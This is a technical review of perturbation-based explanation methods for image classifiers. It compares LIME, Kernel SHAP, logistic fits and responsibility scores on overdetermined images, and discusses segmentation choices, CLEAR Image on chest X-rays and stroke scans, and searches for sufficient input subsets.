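Kernel SHAP obtains Shapley values by fitting LIME's linear equation with different weights. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) gives the weight of a picture with k of its d segments visible as (d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k)). With four segments, the weight is 1/4 when one or three are visible and 1/8 when two are. At k = 0 and k = d the formula divides by zero, which amounts to an infinite weight, so the equation has to match the classifier's output on the empty and full pictures exactly. EITHER and BOTH get the same equation, 0.01 + 0.49L + 0.49R.

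### Logistic regression

A logistic regression fits a linear equation to the logit instead of the probability. A probability of 0.99 has a logit of about 4.6, and 0.01 has a logit of about −4.6. These equations fit the two classifiers:

EITHER: logit = −4.6 + 9.2L + 9.2R

BOTH: logit = −13.8 + 9.2L + 9.2R

For EITHER, the equation gives 0.01 with neither segment visible, 0.99 with one and 0.999999 with both. For BOTH, it gives 0.000001, 0.01 and 0.99. Every prediction is within 0.01 of the true value. (A standard maximum-likelihood fit distributes the errors a little differently and gives coefficients of about 7.8, again the same for both classifiers.)

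The scores are therefore equal again, and the two classifiers' equations differ only in the intercept. Making one segment visible raises the logit from −4.6 to 4.6 for EITHER, but from −13.8 to only −4.6 for BOTH. CLEAR Image uses logistic coefficients as its importance scores and also reports the whole equation. A saliency map coloured by the coefficients alone would look the same for both classifiers.

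### Two degrees of responsibility

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) defines a variable's degree of responsibility as 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest actual cause that includes the variable. In a single-step model, the actual causes are the counterfactual sets. With EITHER, changing the class requires replacing both segments, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. With BOTH, replacing one segment is enough, so each has a responsibility of 1.

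For ReX, Chockler and colleagues define a segment's "sufficient responsibility" as 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient region that includes the segment, or 0 if no sufficient region does. This gives 1 for EITHER and 1/2 for BOTH, the reverse of the other definition.

The ReX paper shows that its score is the ordinary degree of responsibility, applied to the empty picture instead of the full one. When the empty picture belongs to some other class, the cause is that certain segments are missing. The smallest sets of segments whose return would restore the original class are the sufficient regions.

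All the rules together give:

| Score of each segment | EITHER | BOTH |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one segment | 0 | 0.98 |
| Add one segment | 0.98 | 0 |
| LIME's linear fit, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Shapley value | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Logistic coefficient | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Responsibility, from the smallest actual cause | 1/2 | 1 |
| Responsibility, from the smallest sufficient region | 1 | 1/2 |

The three rules in the middle don't show whether hiding one segment would change the result. The two degrees of responsibility do, but only to a reader who knows which definition the method used. They don't measure how much the probability changes, because they depend only on whether the class stays the same.

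### Can a linear equation represent overdetermination?

White and colleagues claim that LIME and Kernel SHAP cannot identify overdetermination because both use simple linear regression. If two segments are each enough for a probability above 0.99, a linear equation would have to exceed 0.99 with the first segment alone, with the second alone and with both. They argue that this is impossible if the total can't be more than 1.

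The equations for EITHER confirm this. The equally weighted fit predicts 0.745 with one segment visible and 1.235 with both, which is impossible for a probability. Kernel SHAP is correct when both segments are visible but predicts 0.50 with one visible, when the true value is 0.99. The poor fit doesn't identify overdetermination either, because the equally weighted fit is just as inaccurate for BOTH, accounting for two-thirds of the variation in the output in each case.

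But the linear equation can be extended. One way is to add an interaction term, like the LR term in the equation for the two patches of fluid:

EITHER: probability = 0.01 + 0.98L + 0.98R − 0.98LR

BOTH: probability = 0.01 + 0.98LR

These equations are exact, and the last term distinguishes the classifiers. Its coefficient is u(both) − u(left) − u(right) + u(neither), which is −0.98 for EITHER and +0.98 for BOTH. A negative value means the segments are partly redundant, and a positive value means their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. When there are other segments, an interaction index averages this quantity over different combinations of them.

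The drawback is the number of terms, since sixty segments form 1,770 pairs, and pairs aren't always enough. If three patches are each sufficient, an equation that is correct when zero, one or two of them are visible has three coefficients of 0.98 and three interactions of −0.98. When all three are visible, the coefficients and interactions cancel out, and the equation predicts 0.01. Correcting this requires another term for the three patches together.

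LIME doesn't require a linear equation. Pihlgren and Främling note that "LIME" originally meant any interpretable model trained to imitate a classifier near one input, and that people came to associate it with linear models because its creators demonstrated it with one. *LIMEtree* (2020) describes a tree-based variant designed to match the classifier perfectly. A tree can represent EITHER with only two tests, first whether the left segment is visible and, if it isn't, whether the right one is.

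Another option, which *Explaining by Removing* mentions for such methods, is to fit the linear equation to logits. With equal weights, the equation for EITHER becomes −2.3 + 4.6L + 4.6R. Converted back to probabilities, its predictions are 0.09 with neither segment, 0.91 with one and 0.999 with both. These aren't exact, but they never exceed 1, and they correctly indicate that one segment is nearly enough.

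Logistic regression can also fail. Suppose the left patch consists of segments a and b, the right patch consists of c and d, and each patch is enough for the classification only when both of its segments are visible. The coefficients of a and b must add up to at least some threshold, and so must those of c and d, so all four must add up to at least twice the threshold. But the coefficients of a and c must add up to less than the threshold, and so must those of b and d, so all four must add up to less than twice the threshold. Because no coefficients can meet both requirements, logistic regression needs interaction terms here too, and CLEAR Image lets the user include them.

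White and colleagues are right that a plain sum of probabilities is the wrong kind of equation for an overdetermined image. That is a good reason to change the equation, but it doesn't rule out LIME's general procedure of perturbing the image and fitting a simpler model.

### Probabilities or logits?

EITHER gives a probability of exactly 0.99 with one segment or two. A third classifier might instead follow the logistic equation −4.6 + 9.2L + 9.2R exactly, so that its probability is 0.99 with one segment and 0.999999 with both. Removing one of the two segments lowers the probability by only 0.01, so the segments look redundant. On the logit scale, however, removing one lowers the output by 9.2, as much as adding one to the empty picture raises it, so the interaction is zero. The classifier adds the segments' contributions on this scale, and the redundancy appears only when it converts the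 total to a probability.

For such a classifier, removing one segment at a time works if the score uses logits. Using logits doesn't solve the problem in every case, however. The X-ray with two patches of fluid has a logit of 3.9 with both patches visible, 3.5 with one covered and −3.2 with both covered. Covering one patch lowers the logit by only 0.4, compared with 7.1 for covering both, so the patches are largely redundant on the logit scale too.

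The choice between probabilities and logits affects the scores but not the sufficient regions or counterfactual sets, because a probability above 0.5 always has a logit above 0, so the class changes at the same point. Differences in logits can mislead about whether the decision depended on a segment, since a step in probability from 0.99 to 0.999999 counts as much as one from 0.01 to 0.99. However, differences in probability can greatly understate how much evidence a segment provided to the network.

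### Moving the boundary between segments

All these scores also depend on how the image is divided into segments. If we cut the left segment in EITHER into two halves, and both are needed to do what the whole segment did, the classifier behaves like BOTH within the left segment. The sufficient regions are then the right segment alone and the two left halves together.

| Rule | Each segment before the cut | Right segment after | Each left half after |
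|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one segment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one segment | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.49 | 0.735 | 0.245 |
| Shapley value | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Logistic coefficient | 9.2 | 18.4 | 9.2 |
| Responsibility, actual cause | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Responsibility, sufficient region | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

The classifier and the picture haven't changed, but the right segment's Shapley score is now four times that of either left half. The left side's total Shapley score has dropped from 0.49 to 0.33. With the equally weighted linear fit, the left halves' scores still add up to 0.49, but the right segment's score has risen by 50%.

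Cutting the left side in two can also raise its total score. If each left half were enough by itself, the three segments would have equal Shapley values of 0.33, and the left side's total would be 0.65.

In Garreau and Mardaoui's analysis, a segment that contains the whole shape a detector needs gets a score of 1. If even a tiny part of the shape falls into a neighbouring segment, both segments get roughly 1/2.

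### Colour-based segments and segmentation models

Most common segmentation algorithms group pixels by low-level features such as colour and position. Quickshift finds dense clusters of pixels that are similar in both. SLIC uses the same two features, but it starts from a chosen number of centres and produces more compact segments. Felzenszwalb's algorithm treats the pixels as a network of neighbours and joins similar ones. None of these algorithms recognises objects, so a boundary may well run through a dog's face.

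Pihlgren and Främling tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring rule on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They covered each photograph in steps, once starting with the lowest-scoring pixels and once with the highest, and compared the average probabilities. A larger difference indicates a better ranking. With one score per segment, replacing a 7 by 7 grid with SLIC segments raised LIME's average result from 15.0 to 17.4 percentage points. On the same segments, the results of LIME, Kernel SHAP and RISE never differed by more than 1.4 points. RISE scores a segment by averaging the probability over the pictures where that segment is visible.

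The number of random perturbed images mattered even more. LIME scored 6.8 with 50 images, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with 4,000 or 8,000. But the test uses only the order of the importance scores, so it could not detect the problem with EITHER and BOTH, where the order is the same.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, studied a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned documents. They ran LIME repeatedly on the same invoices, budgets and forms, changing only the random sample of perturbed images. They measured how well the segment rankings agreed using rank correlation, where 1 means that every run put the segments in the same order.

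| Segments | Agreement between runs | Variation explained by the linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Boxes around text | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how well the segments match the layout and partly to how many there are. The number of segments seems to matter more for stability. A plain grid gave the most stable result even though it ignores the text, and agreement fell from 0.875 to 0.615 when they combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids. Stability alone is also easy to achieve, since a picture treated as one segment would get the same ranking every time.

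More seriously, the comparison of documents showed that an engineer using the SLIC maps could easily have missed the classifier's reliance on identification codes. Many documents in this collection carry codes that reveal their class, and classifiers have learned to use them. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. With SLIC segments, the code was among the top five in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. Telnoff and colleagues think SLIC had merged the small code with the background around it.

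*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces the colour-based algorithms with Segment Anything, a large model trained to pick out objects and their parts. Its segments can overlap, as a car and its doors do, so the method arranges them in a tree. LIME scores the large segments first, and the user can then choose to divide the most important ones and score their parts.

They compared Segment Anything with four older algorithms on 100 photographs, adjusting each to produce a similar number of segments, about 21 on average. Each explanation consisted of up to three high-scoring segments.

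| Segmentation | Class changed when the explanation was removed | Class stayed when only the explanation was kept | Average user rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 2.59 |

The first two columns count photographs. Segment Anything did much better on the necessity test but hardly any better on the sufficiency test, where Watershed slightly outperformed it. Redundancy could explain this pattern. If an algorithm cuts a dog into five pieces and two of them are enough for the classifier to output "dog", keeping the three highest-scoring pieces preserves the class, but removing them may leave enough of the dog to preserve it too. A segment that contains the whole dog passes both tests. The explanations from Segment Anything also covered somewhat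 more of the picture than the others, which may have helped.

When the number of segments was roughly equal, the choice of algorithm hardly affected stability. Knab and colleagues ran each explanation 16 times, and the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.010 with Segment Anything and 0.011 or 0.012 with the other algorithms. (They report a larger advantage for Segment Anything when there are more segments.) This supports the view that Quickshift's very low agreement on documents came largely from having too many segments.

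The replacement value also affects stability. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes a test with fixed segments and ten runs on each of 100 images. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rankings of the top ten segments agreed at 0.889 for ordinary LIME and at 0.852 and 0.723 for two variants that use inpainting. LIME-G, from Agarwal and Nguyen, had the lowest agreement, but in their own test its maps changed much less than LIME's when they switched from 50 segments to 150.

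The 87 people who rated the explanations clearly preferred whole objects. Whole-object segments make the maps easier to read, but this preference isn't evidence that the classifier uses whole objects. If it relies on a dog's collar, a segment containing the entire dog will get a high score and hide the collar, much as SLIC hid the identification codes. Dividing the highest-scoring segments and scoring their parts should help. Knab and colleagues warn that their approach may do worse than traditional segmentation when identifying the meaningful features takes specialist knowledge, as with fluid on a chest X-ray.

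## CLEAR Image: a contrast image, counterfactuals and a regression equation

CLEAR Image explains a classification by comparing the image with a generated version that belongs to the foil class. It turns the differences into segments, replaces the segments in many combinations, and fits a logistic equation to the classifier's outputs. It uses the equation to check whether the image is overdetermined. White and colleagues describe the method in a 2021 preprint and a fuller 2023 article.

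### The original version, for tables

*Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) introduced CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression) for classifiers that work on tables of data. In its example, a lender turns down Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 but would have got the loan at $35,000. CLEAR finds the $35,000 threshold by raising the salary in small steps until the classifier's decision changes. It then fits a regression equation to about 200 imaginary applicants similar to Mr Jones, half of them on each side of the decision boundary, and solves the equation for the salary at which the decision should change. If the equation gives $34,600, the fidelity error is $400, the difference between the two salaries.

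LIME has no such check, and its equations can be badly wrong without the user knowing. White and d'Avila Garcez ran LIME's tutorial example, in which a classifier identifies species of iris. In about 20% of the explanations, the equation's output differed from the classifier's probability by more than 0.4. Across five datasets, CLEAR's fidelity was on average over 40% higher than LIME's. However, the measure favours CLEAR, which, unlike LIME, chooses its imaginary applicants to make the equation accurate as far as the boundary.

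In an image, a segment is either replaced or not, so there is no amount to solve for. CLEAR Image therefore defines the fidelity error as the difference between the probability that the equation predicts for a perturbed image and the probability that the classifier gives for the same image.

### Making a healthy version of the X-ray

To explain why an X-ray is classified as "pleural effusion" rather than "healthy", CLEAR Image needs a contrast image showing the same chest without the fluid. To generate this image, White and colleagues trained StarGAN v2, a GAN that translates images from one class into another. They also used the diseased X-ray as the style reference so that the two images would look alike.

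StarGAN v2 alters the whole X-ray, including parts unrelated to the disease. White and colleagues therefore used another network to outline the lungs, pasted only the generated lung area onto the original X-ray, and blurred the joins. The blended images were closer to real healthy X-rays, as measured by FID, than copies with the lungs blurred or blacked out were.

Because of the pasting, everything outside the lungs is identical in the two pictures and can't receive an importance score. White and colleagues consider this an advantage because it limits the explanation to the relevant part of the X-ray. But people often want an explanation because they don't know whether the classifier uses the relevant part. If the classifier relied on a hospital's mark in the corner of the picture, CLEAR Image could not show this. The contrast image provides a partial check. If the classifier gives it a probability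 of pleural effusion close to 0, as in White and colleagues' example, nothing outside the lungs can be enough for the diagnosis by itself, though a mark there could still be necessary.

### Choosing the segments

Subtracting one picture from the other gives a difference mask, which shows where they differ and by how much. The largest differences are an obvious place to look, but they aren't always what matters to the classifier. In one X-ray the mask contained four segments, and two of them turned out to be irrelevant. Of the others, one was far more important than its neighbour. White and colleagues also found that the mask often misses regions that matter, so they add segments from the areas where the difference is small:

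1. Turn the areas with large differences into segments. The threshold in the X-ray experiments was 0.3.
2. Elsewhere, apply a much lower threshold (0.035), keep the largest connected areas and trim their edges. Divide these areas with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which uses only the original picture.
3. Replace each segment in turn with the matching part of the contrast image, and see whether any single replacement changes the class.
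4. If none does, raise the minimum segment size by 25 pixels and divide the areas in step 2 again. The minimum starts at 250 pixels, about 0.4% of the picture. Stop when a single segment changes the class or when the number of segments reaches a set limit.

The last two steps affect how often the method finds overdetermination. If two segments are each enough for the result, the procedure will normally keep enlarging the segments, and may stop at a division in which changing one segment alone changes the result, so the image no longer counts as overdetermined. But a larger segment also contains more of the evidence, so it is more likely to be enough for the result by itself. It isn't clear which effect is stronger.

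### From perturbed images to an equation

With the segments fixed, the rest goes like this:

1. Make a perturbed image for every combination of one, two, three or four segments, using the contrast image for the replacement values. Twelve segments give 12 + 66 + 220 + 495 = 793 images.
2. Run the classifier on all of them and list the counterfactual sets, with 0.5 as the decision boundary.
3. Write each perturbed image as a row of numbers, with 1 for an original segment and 0 for a replaced one, followed by the probability. An image with the first of four segments replaced and a probability of 0.75 becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 0.75.
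4. Fit a logistic regression to the rows in steps, adding or dropping one segment at a time. The Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises each extra coefficient, decides which segments stay.
5. Use the coefficients as importance scores.
6. Find every segment that, according to the equation, gives a probability above 0.99 when all the others are replaced. White and colleagues call these sufficient causes, and an image with two or more of them is overdetermined.
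7. Calculate the fidelity error for each counterfactual set.

The user can then allow more segments or interaction terms and rerun the regression if a more accurate equation seems worth the extra complexity. The X-ray experiments allowed at most six segments and no interactions. An explanation took 38 seconds on a desktop computer.

Step 4 gives the rows for counterfactual sets more weight than the others. In the settings listed in White and colleagues' preprint, the weight is 200. If three of the 793 images are counterfactuals, they have 600 of the 1,390 units of weight, or 43%. This makes the equation more accurate near the decision boundary, where LIME's equations tend to be inaccurate.

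It also makes the fidelity errors less informative. White and colleagues report low errors and conclude that the coefficients are accurate for the segments that matter to the counterfactuals. But the errors are measured on the same images that the regression was made to fit most closely. A better test would leave some counterfactuals out of the fit and measure how well the equation predicts them. The method also reports how well the equation fits the data as a whole.

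### Two X-rays

White and colleagues illustrate the method with two different X-rays. Call them A and B.

The classifier gives X-ray A a probability of 1 for pleural effusion. Replacing segment 4 or segment 11 alone leaves the probability unchanged, but replacing both lowers it to 0.43, which changes the classification to "healthy". The regression equation predicts 0.44, so the fidelity error is 0.01. Replacing segments 3 and 11 together also changes the class. Some other segments have negative scores, so they lower the probability of pleural effusion. Grad-CAM would not have shown this, because it sets negative values to zero.

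We can infer more from the two counterfactual sets than White and colleagues do. If {4, 11} and {3, 11} are the only ones and the classifier is monotonic, the sufficient regions are {11} and {3, 4}, the minimal sets that share a segment with both. These don't overlap, so X-ray A is overdetermined at a threshold of 0.5. CLEAR Image would not report this, because by default it considers only single segments and requires a probability above 0.99.

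For X-ray B, the equation has an intercept of −4.9, and segment 9 has a coefficient of 11.7. The calculation uses logits:

- With every segment replaced, the logit is −4.9, a probability of about 0.01.
- A probability of 0.99 needs a logit of 4.6.
- Restoring segment 9 alone gives −4.9 + 11.7 = 6.8, a probability of 0.999.
- Restoring segment 11 alone also gives more than 4.6, so its coefficient must be above 9.5.

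Segments 9 and 11 are therefore both sufficient causes, and the method reports overdetermination.

Replacing only segments 9 and 11 does not make the X-ray "healthy", though someone who read only this part of the output might expect it to. According to the preprint, the class changes only when segments 4, 9, 11 and 12 are all replaced. The equation then predicts a probability of 0.08, and the classifier gives 0.09. If any one of the four is left in place, with the rest of the original X-ray around it, the probability stays above 0.5.

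The two results are consistent because they use different thresholds. Segments 4 and 12 don't count as sufficient causes at 0.99, but they can help keep the probability above 0.5. The other segments in the equation also help. Together they must add about 2.5 to the logit, because a probability of 0.08 is a logit of −2.4, which is 2.5 higher than the intercept.

### Are the sufficient causes really sufficient?

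White and colleagues say that restoring segment 9 guarantees a probability above 0.99 whatever happens to the other segments. Segment 9 brings the logit to 6.8, which is 2.2 above the 4.6 required, so the claim is true only if the negative coefficients of the other segments add up to more than −2.2. If another segment had a coefficient of −3, restoring it as well would reduce the logit to 3.8 and the probability to 0.98. The class would still be "pleural effusion", but the effect as White and colleagues define it would be gone. This could well happen in practice, since X-ray A has segments with negative scores. It is easy to check from the equation by adding the intercept, the segment's coefficient and all the negative coefficients, and seeing whether the total is still above 4.6.

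A more serious difficulty is that the equation's prediction for an image with only one original segment is an extrapolation. Whether segment 9 is enough depends on what the classifier does when every other segment has been replaced. The regression data in the 2023 article come from images with at most four segments replaced, so with twelve segments, at least eight are always visible.

To see how this could go wrong, suppose a classifier outputs "diseased" if segment 9 or 11 is visible and at least three of the other ten are visible too. If at most four of the twelve segments are replaced, at least six of the other ten remain, so the second requirement is always met in the data. The regression would therefore produce the same equation as for a classifier without that requirement. It would list segments 9 and 11 as sufficient causes, although neither is enough without three of the other ten.

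The preprint describes a slightly different procedure, which adds perturbed images with randomly chosen replacements and, if necessary, more images near the decision boundary. This helps only a little, because if each of twelve segments has an even chance of being replaced, only about one image in 4,096 will keep segment 9 alone. The 1,000 samples specified in the settings will probably not include one.

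The obvious check is to run the classifier on an image with only segment 9 left. White and colleagues don't report doing so. They say that sufficient causes can be read off the equation, and in the preprint's pseudocode the step that looks for overdetermination receives only the equation, while the step that looks for counterfactuals receives the classifier. The fidelity errors don't provide this check, because they concern only the counterfactuals. Testing every segment directly would add twelve images to the 793.

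The extrapolation is less risky than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the contrast image is the case in which every segment has been replaced, and for X-ray B both the classifier and the equation give it a probability close to 0. Second, the replacement values come from a healthy lung, so an image with eleven of its twelve segments replaced still looks like a chest X-ray, whereas one with eleven black patches would not.

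### The experiment with shapes

White and colleagues first tested the method on artificial pictures whose labelling rule they knew. Every picture contains a set of concentric circles, a large ellipse and a small ellipse. A picture counts as diseased if it has a square inside the large ellipse and either a triangle anywhere or a thin outline on the small ellipse.

A logistic equation can represent this rule without interaction terms. For example, with invented coefficients:

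logit = −23 + 18.4 × square + 9.2 × triangle + 9.2 × thin outline

| Visible | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Square | −4.6 | 0.01 |
| Triangle and thin outline | −4.6 | 0.01 |
| Square and triangle | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Square, triangle and thin outline | 13.8 | 0.999999 |

In White and colleagues' example, CLEAR Image's equation gives a value above 4.6 only when the square is present with at least one of the other two features.

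The CLEAR Image paper calls a picture with all three features a type of overdetermination, because the square is sufficient with either the triangle or the thin outline. These two sufficient regions aren't separate, since both contain the square, and replacing the square alone would change the class. The default search for sufficient causes would find none in this picture, because no single segment is enough. The user has to work out the sufficient combinations from the regression equation.

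### The experiment with chest X-rays

The second experiment used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. A program had labelled them from the radiologists' reports. White and colleagues kept only X-rays whose sole finding was pleural effusion and X-rays with no findings. They took one frontal X-ray per patient and manually removed images that were mislabelled, distorted or largely hidden by medical devices. That left 2,440 images, and they used about 80% of them for training.

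The two networks trained on these images, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, had validation accuracies of 98.8% and 97.5%. The explanations were about equally good for both. The task was much easier than reading X-rays in a hospital, where patients often have several conditions at once and the images may be poor, so the results may not hold there.

A hospital doctor marked the fluid on 95 test X-rays. White and colleagues then used two measures to compare the doctor's markings with saliency maps from CLEAR Image, Grad-CAM, LIME and Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the area of a given size that has the greatest effect on the output.

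The first is a pointing game. Existing versions check whether the brightest point of a map falls on the target, which doesn't work well when there are several targets or when a whole segment has the same brightness. White and colleagues' version goes like this:

1. Divide the picture into 49 squares and note which ones contain each target.
2. Give each square the average brightness of the saliency map inside it.
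3. Go through the squares from brightest to dimmest, counting a hit if the square contains part of a target and a miss if it doesn't.
4. Stop when every target has at least one hit. The score is the number of hits divided by the number of squares visited.

Suppose there is fluid on both sides. If the two brightest squares are on the left patch, the third is on healthy lung and the fourth is on the right patch, the score is 3/4. A map that highlights only the left patch will usually score badly, because the game continues through the dim squares until it reaches the right patch. This makes the game a suitable measure for images that may be overdetermined.

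The second measure is an overlap score, usually called intersection over union. A pixel counts as bright if its brightness is above 70% of the map's maximum. The score is the number of pixels that are both bright and on a target, divided by the number that are bright, on a target, or both. If 3,000 pixels are bright, 4,000 are on a target, and 2,000 are both, the score is 2,000/5,000, or 0.4. (The preprint sets the cut-off at the 70th percentile instead, which would make 30% of every picture bright.) White and colleagues point out that this score can be too high for a map that misses small targets. If one target has 4,000 pixels and another has 200, a map that covers the large one exactly and misses the small one scores 0.95.

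In the pointing game, CLEAR Image outperformed the other methods by an average of 31% on the shapes and 27% on the X-rays. It also had the highest overlap score at each of the four brightness cut-offs that White and colleagues tried on the X-rays, although they say the scores leave room for better segmentation.

Three variants of CLEAR Image show what the contrast image contributes. One replaces the method's segmentation with Felzenszwalb's algorithm alone, one uses black patches instead of the healthy lung as replacement values, and one does both. The full method did best, which supports using a contrast image both to guide the segmentation and to supply replacement values.

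The comparison with other methods is less fair. The doctor's markings are all in the lungs, and CLEAR Image's contrast image differs from the original only in the lungs. Grad-CAM, LIME and Extremal Perturbation were not restricted in this way, and any brightness outside the lungs counted against them. White and colleagues could have restricted all four maps to the lung area, which would have shown how much of the 27% comes from the explanations themselves. Only one doctor marked the images, so we don't know how closely a second doctor's markings would have matched. Even a perfect match between a map and a doctor's markings would not prove that the classifier used the marked area.

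### How many segments does it take?

The experiment also shows how many segments had to be replaced before an X-ray became "healthy":

| Segments in the smallest change | Share of X-rays |
|---|---|
| One | 17% |
| Two | 30% |
| Three | 24% |
| Four | 24% |
| None found with up to four | 5% |

In 83% of the X-rays, then, no single segment passed the necessity test, even though the segmentation procedure had enlarged segments to make a pass more likely. This is probably the most useful result in the paper, and it doesn't depend on the regression, because the method found the counterfactuals by running the classifier.

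CLEAR Image reported overdetermination in only 17% of the X-rays. Those X-rays are presumably different from the 17% in the table's first row, where a single replacement changed the class.

In the remaining two-thirds or so of the X-rays, no single segment was necessary, but the method did not find two segments that were each enough. Some may resemble X-ray A, where one of the sufficient regions seems to consist of two segments. In others, each patch may be enough for 0.9 but not for 0.99, or the evidence may be spread over many segments, any few of which are enough. The 17% could therefore underestimate how often there are separate sufficient regions. It could also be an overestimate, if some of the sufficient causes would fail a direct test. And if it refers to the 95 marked X-rays, it is about 16 X-rays, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 26%.

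### Was it the first?

White and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, CLEAR Image is the first explanation method that can identify overdetermination. It seems to be the first to look for it under that name, with a definition from the philosophical literature, but others had already looked for the same thing in different terms. Structured attention graphs, a method from 2020, search a picture for several sufficient regions. The complete lists of minimal changes that Ignatiev and colleagues studied the same year also reveal any separate sufficient sets.

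Methods for finding a single sufficient set are older still. White and d'Avila Garcez themselves describe Anchors, a 2018 method from the creators of LIME. It looks for a rule that is enough, with high probability, to keep the class the same whatever the other features are. Finding one such rule doesn't establish overdetermination, because there may be no second one.

The two counterfactual sets of X-ray A suggest that a method can identify overdetermination without an equation, contrary to another claim by White and colleagues. Sufficient regions inferred from these sets need checking, but the equation does too.

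### The need for a contrast image

White and colleagues regard the contrast image as the method's main limitation. It must line up with the original, or the replacement segments will not fit. Training a GAN to produce one takes a lot of data, which specialised fields often lack, and the training can be unstable or yield images with too little variety. Without a contrast image, CLEAR Image can use black or blurred patches and ordinary segmentation instead. White and colleagues expect its fidelity would then be about the same as LIME's, but the user would at least see the fidelity errors.

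They have not tested whether people understand the explanations, and they acknowledge that readers without technical training may find them difficult. They think objective tests of fidelity should come before any user study.

CLEAR Image doesn't need a GAN for brain scans, because researchers routinely align them to a common template, so a scan from another patient can serve as the contrast image. White, Saranti and colleagues (2024) used CLEAR Image this way in *Predicting recovery following stroke*. Using scans from 758 stroke survivors, they trained a network to predict whether each person's ability to describe a picture aloud was in the normal range. They used 116 regions from a standard brain atlas as the segments and took the replacement values from a scan with a low predicted probability.

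The segments form about 7.4 million combinations of up to four, too many for the method to try them all, so each explanation used a sample of more than 1,000 perturbed images. Averaging the importance scores over 100 predictions turned the local explanations into something close to a global one. The twelve highest-ranking regions were all in the left hemisphere, where the regions most relevant to language difficulties after a stroke are known to lie.

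They then trained a new network on pictures that contained only the top eight regions. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for people with and without language difficulties) was 0.811, compared with 0.807 for a network trained on the whole brain. When they added symbols for three facts about each patient, such as the initial severity of the language difficulties, balanced accuracy was 0.854 with the top seven regions and 0.829 with the whole brain.

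Most of the brain could therefore be left out without losing accuracy, so the ranking is useful for choosing what to train on. The result is weaker evidence that the importance scores describe the original network correctly. The regions kept their full resolution, while the whole-brain pictures had to be shrunk, and the team did not compare the top eight regions with eight chosen at random or by another method. A stroke also tends to damage several neighbouring regions at once, so many other selections might have done nearly as well. Even the top three regions gave a balanced accuracy above 0.79.

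## Finding every region that is enough, and how common they are

CLEAR Image reported overdetermination in 17% of chest X-rays, but it searched only for single segments that are sufficient on their own. A sufficient region can also consist of several segments, and there are too many combinations to test them all. A picture divided into a 7 by 7 grid has 2⁴⁹ possible sets of squares, about 563 trillion. The methods that look for several sufficient regions therefore all take shortcuts and can miss some.

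### Removing pixels until none are left

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, call separate sufficient regions "sufficient input subsets". The user chooses a threshold, such as a probability of 0.7, and the search goes like this:

1. Start with the whole picture. Try masking each pixel in turn (giving it the average value from the dataset), and mask the one whose loss leaves the probability highest.
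2. Do the same with the remaining pixels until every pixel is masked, and record the order.
3. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the probability reaches the threshold. The restored pixels are the first region.
4. Mask that region permanently and go back to step 1 with the rest. Stop when everything that remains is no longer enough.

Suppose the X-ray with two patches of fluid has only three "pixels", the left patch, the right patch and the rest, and the threshold is 0.5. The search masks the rest first, because that leaves the probability at 0.98. It then masks one of the patches, say the left, which leaves 0.96, and finally masks the right. Restoring the right patch brings the probability back to 0.96, so that patch is the first region. The picture still gets 0.97 with that patch permanently masked, and the second round finds the left patch. If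 the classifier needed both patches, the first round would return the pair and there would be no second region.

Working backwards helps when pixels affect the probability only in combination. A search that started with an empty picture and added the most useful pixel each time would have no basis for choosing, because no single pixel would raise the probability. Masking every pixel before restoring any also matters. With one handwritten 9, the probability fell below 0.7 and then rose again as more pixels were masked, so stopping at the first drop would have produced a needlessly large region.

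Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single pixel from a region drops the probability below the threshold, and that masking all the regions together does too. But the search may find fewer non-overlapping regions than is possible. Suppose {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d} are each enough. If the search finds {b, c} first, only a and d remain, and together they are not enough, so it reports one region instead of the two it could have found, {a, b} and {c, d}.

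The search is also slow. Finding the first region takes 307,720 runs of the classifier in a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, and would take about 1.26 billion in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

In one beer review, three separate groups of words were each enough for a network to predict a high rating for aroma, but the DNA sequences that Carter and colleagues tested generally had only one region that was enough for the prediction.

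### Regions that people can't recognise

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the same idea to photographs. They began with CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and used the backward search to reduce each one to 5% of its pixels, about 51 out of 1,024. A network trained on whole photographs classified 94.8% of these reduced images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the whole photographs. When the 5% was chosen at random, the network did no better than guessing. Four people shown reduced images of this kind classified 19.2% correctly.

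Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people. They argue that the pixels contain real statistical patterns, because new networks trained only on the remnants classified other remnants with 95.0% accuracy, almost as well as ordinary networks do on whole photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for one trained on whole photographs.

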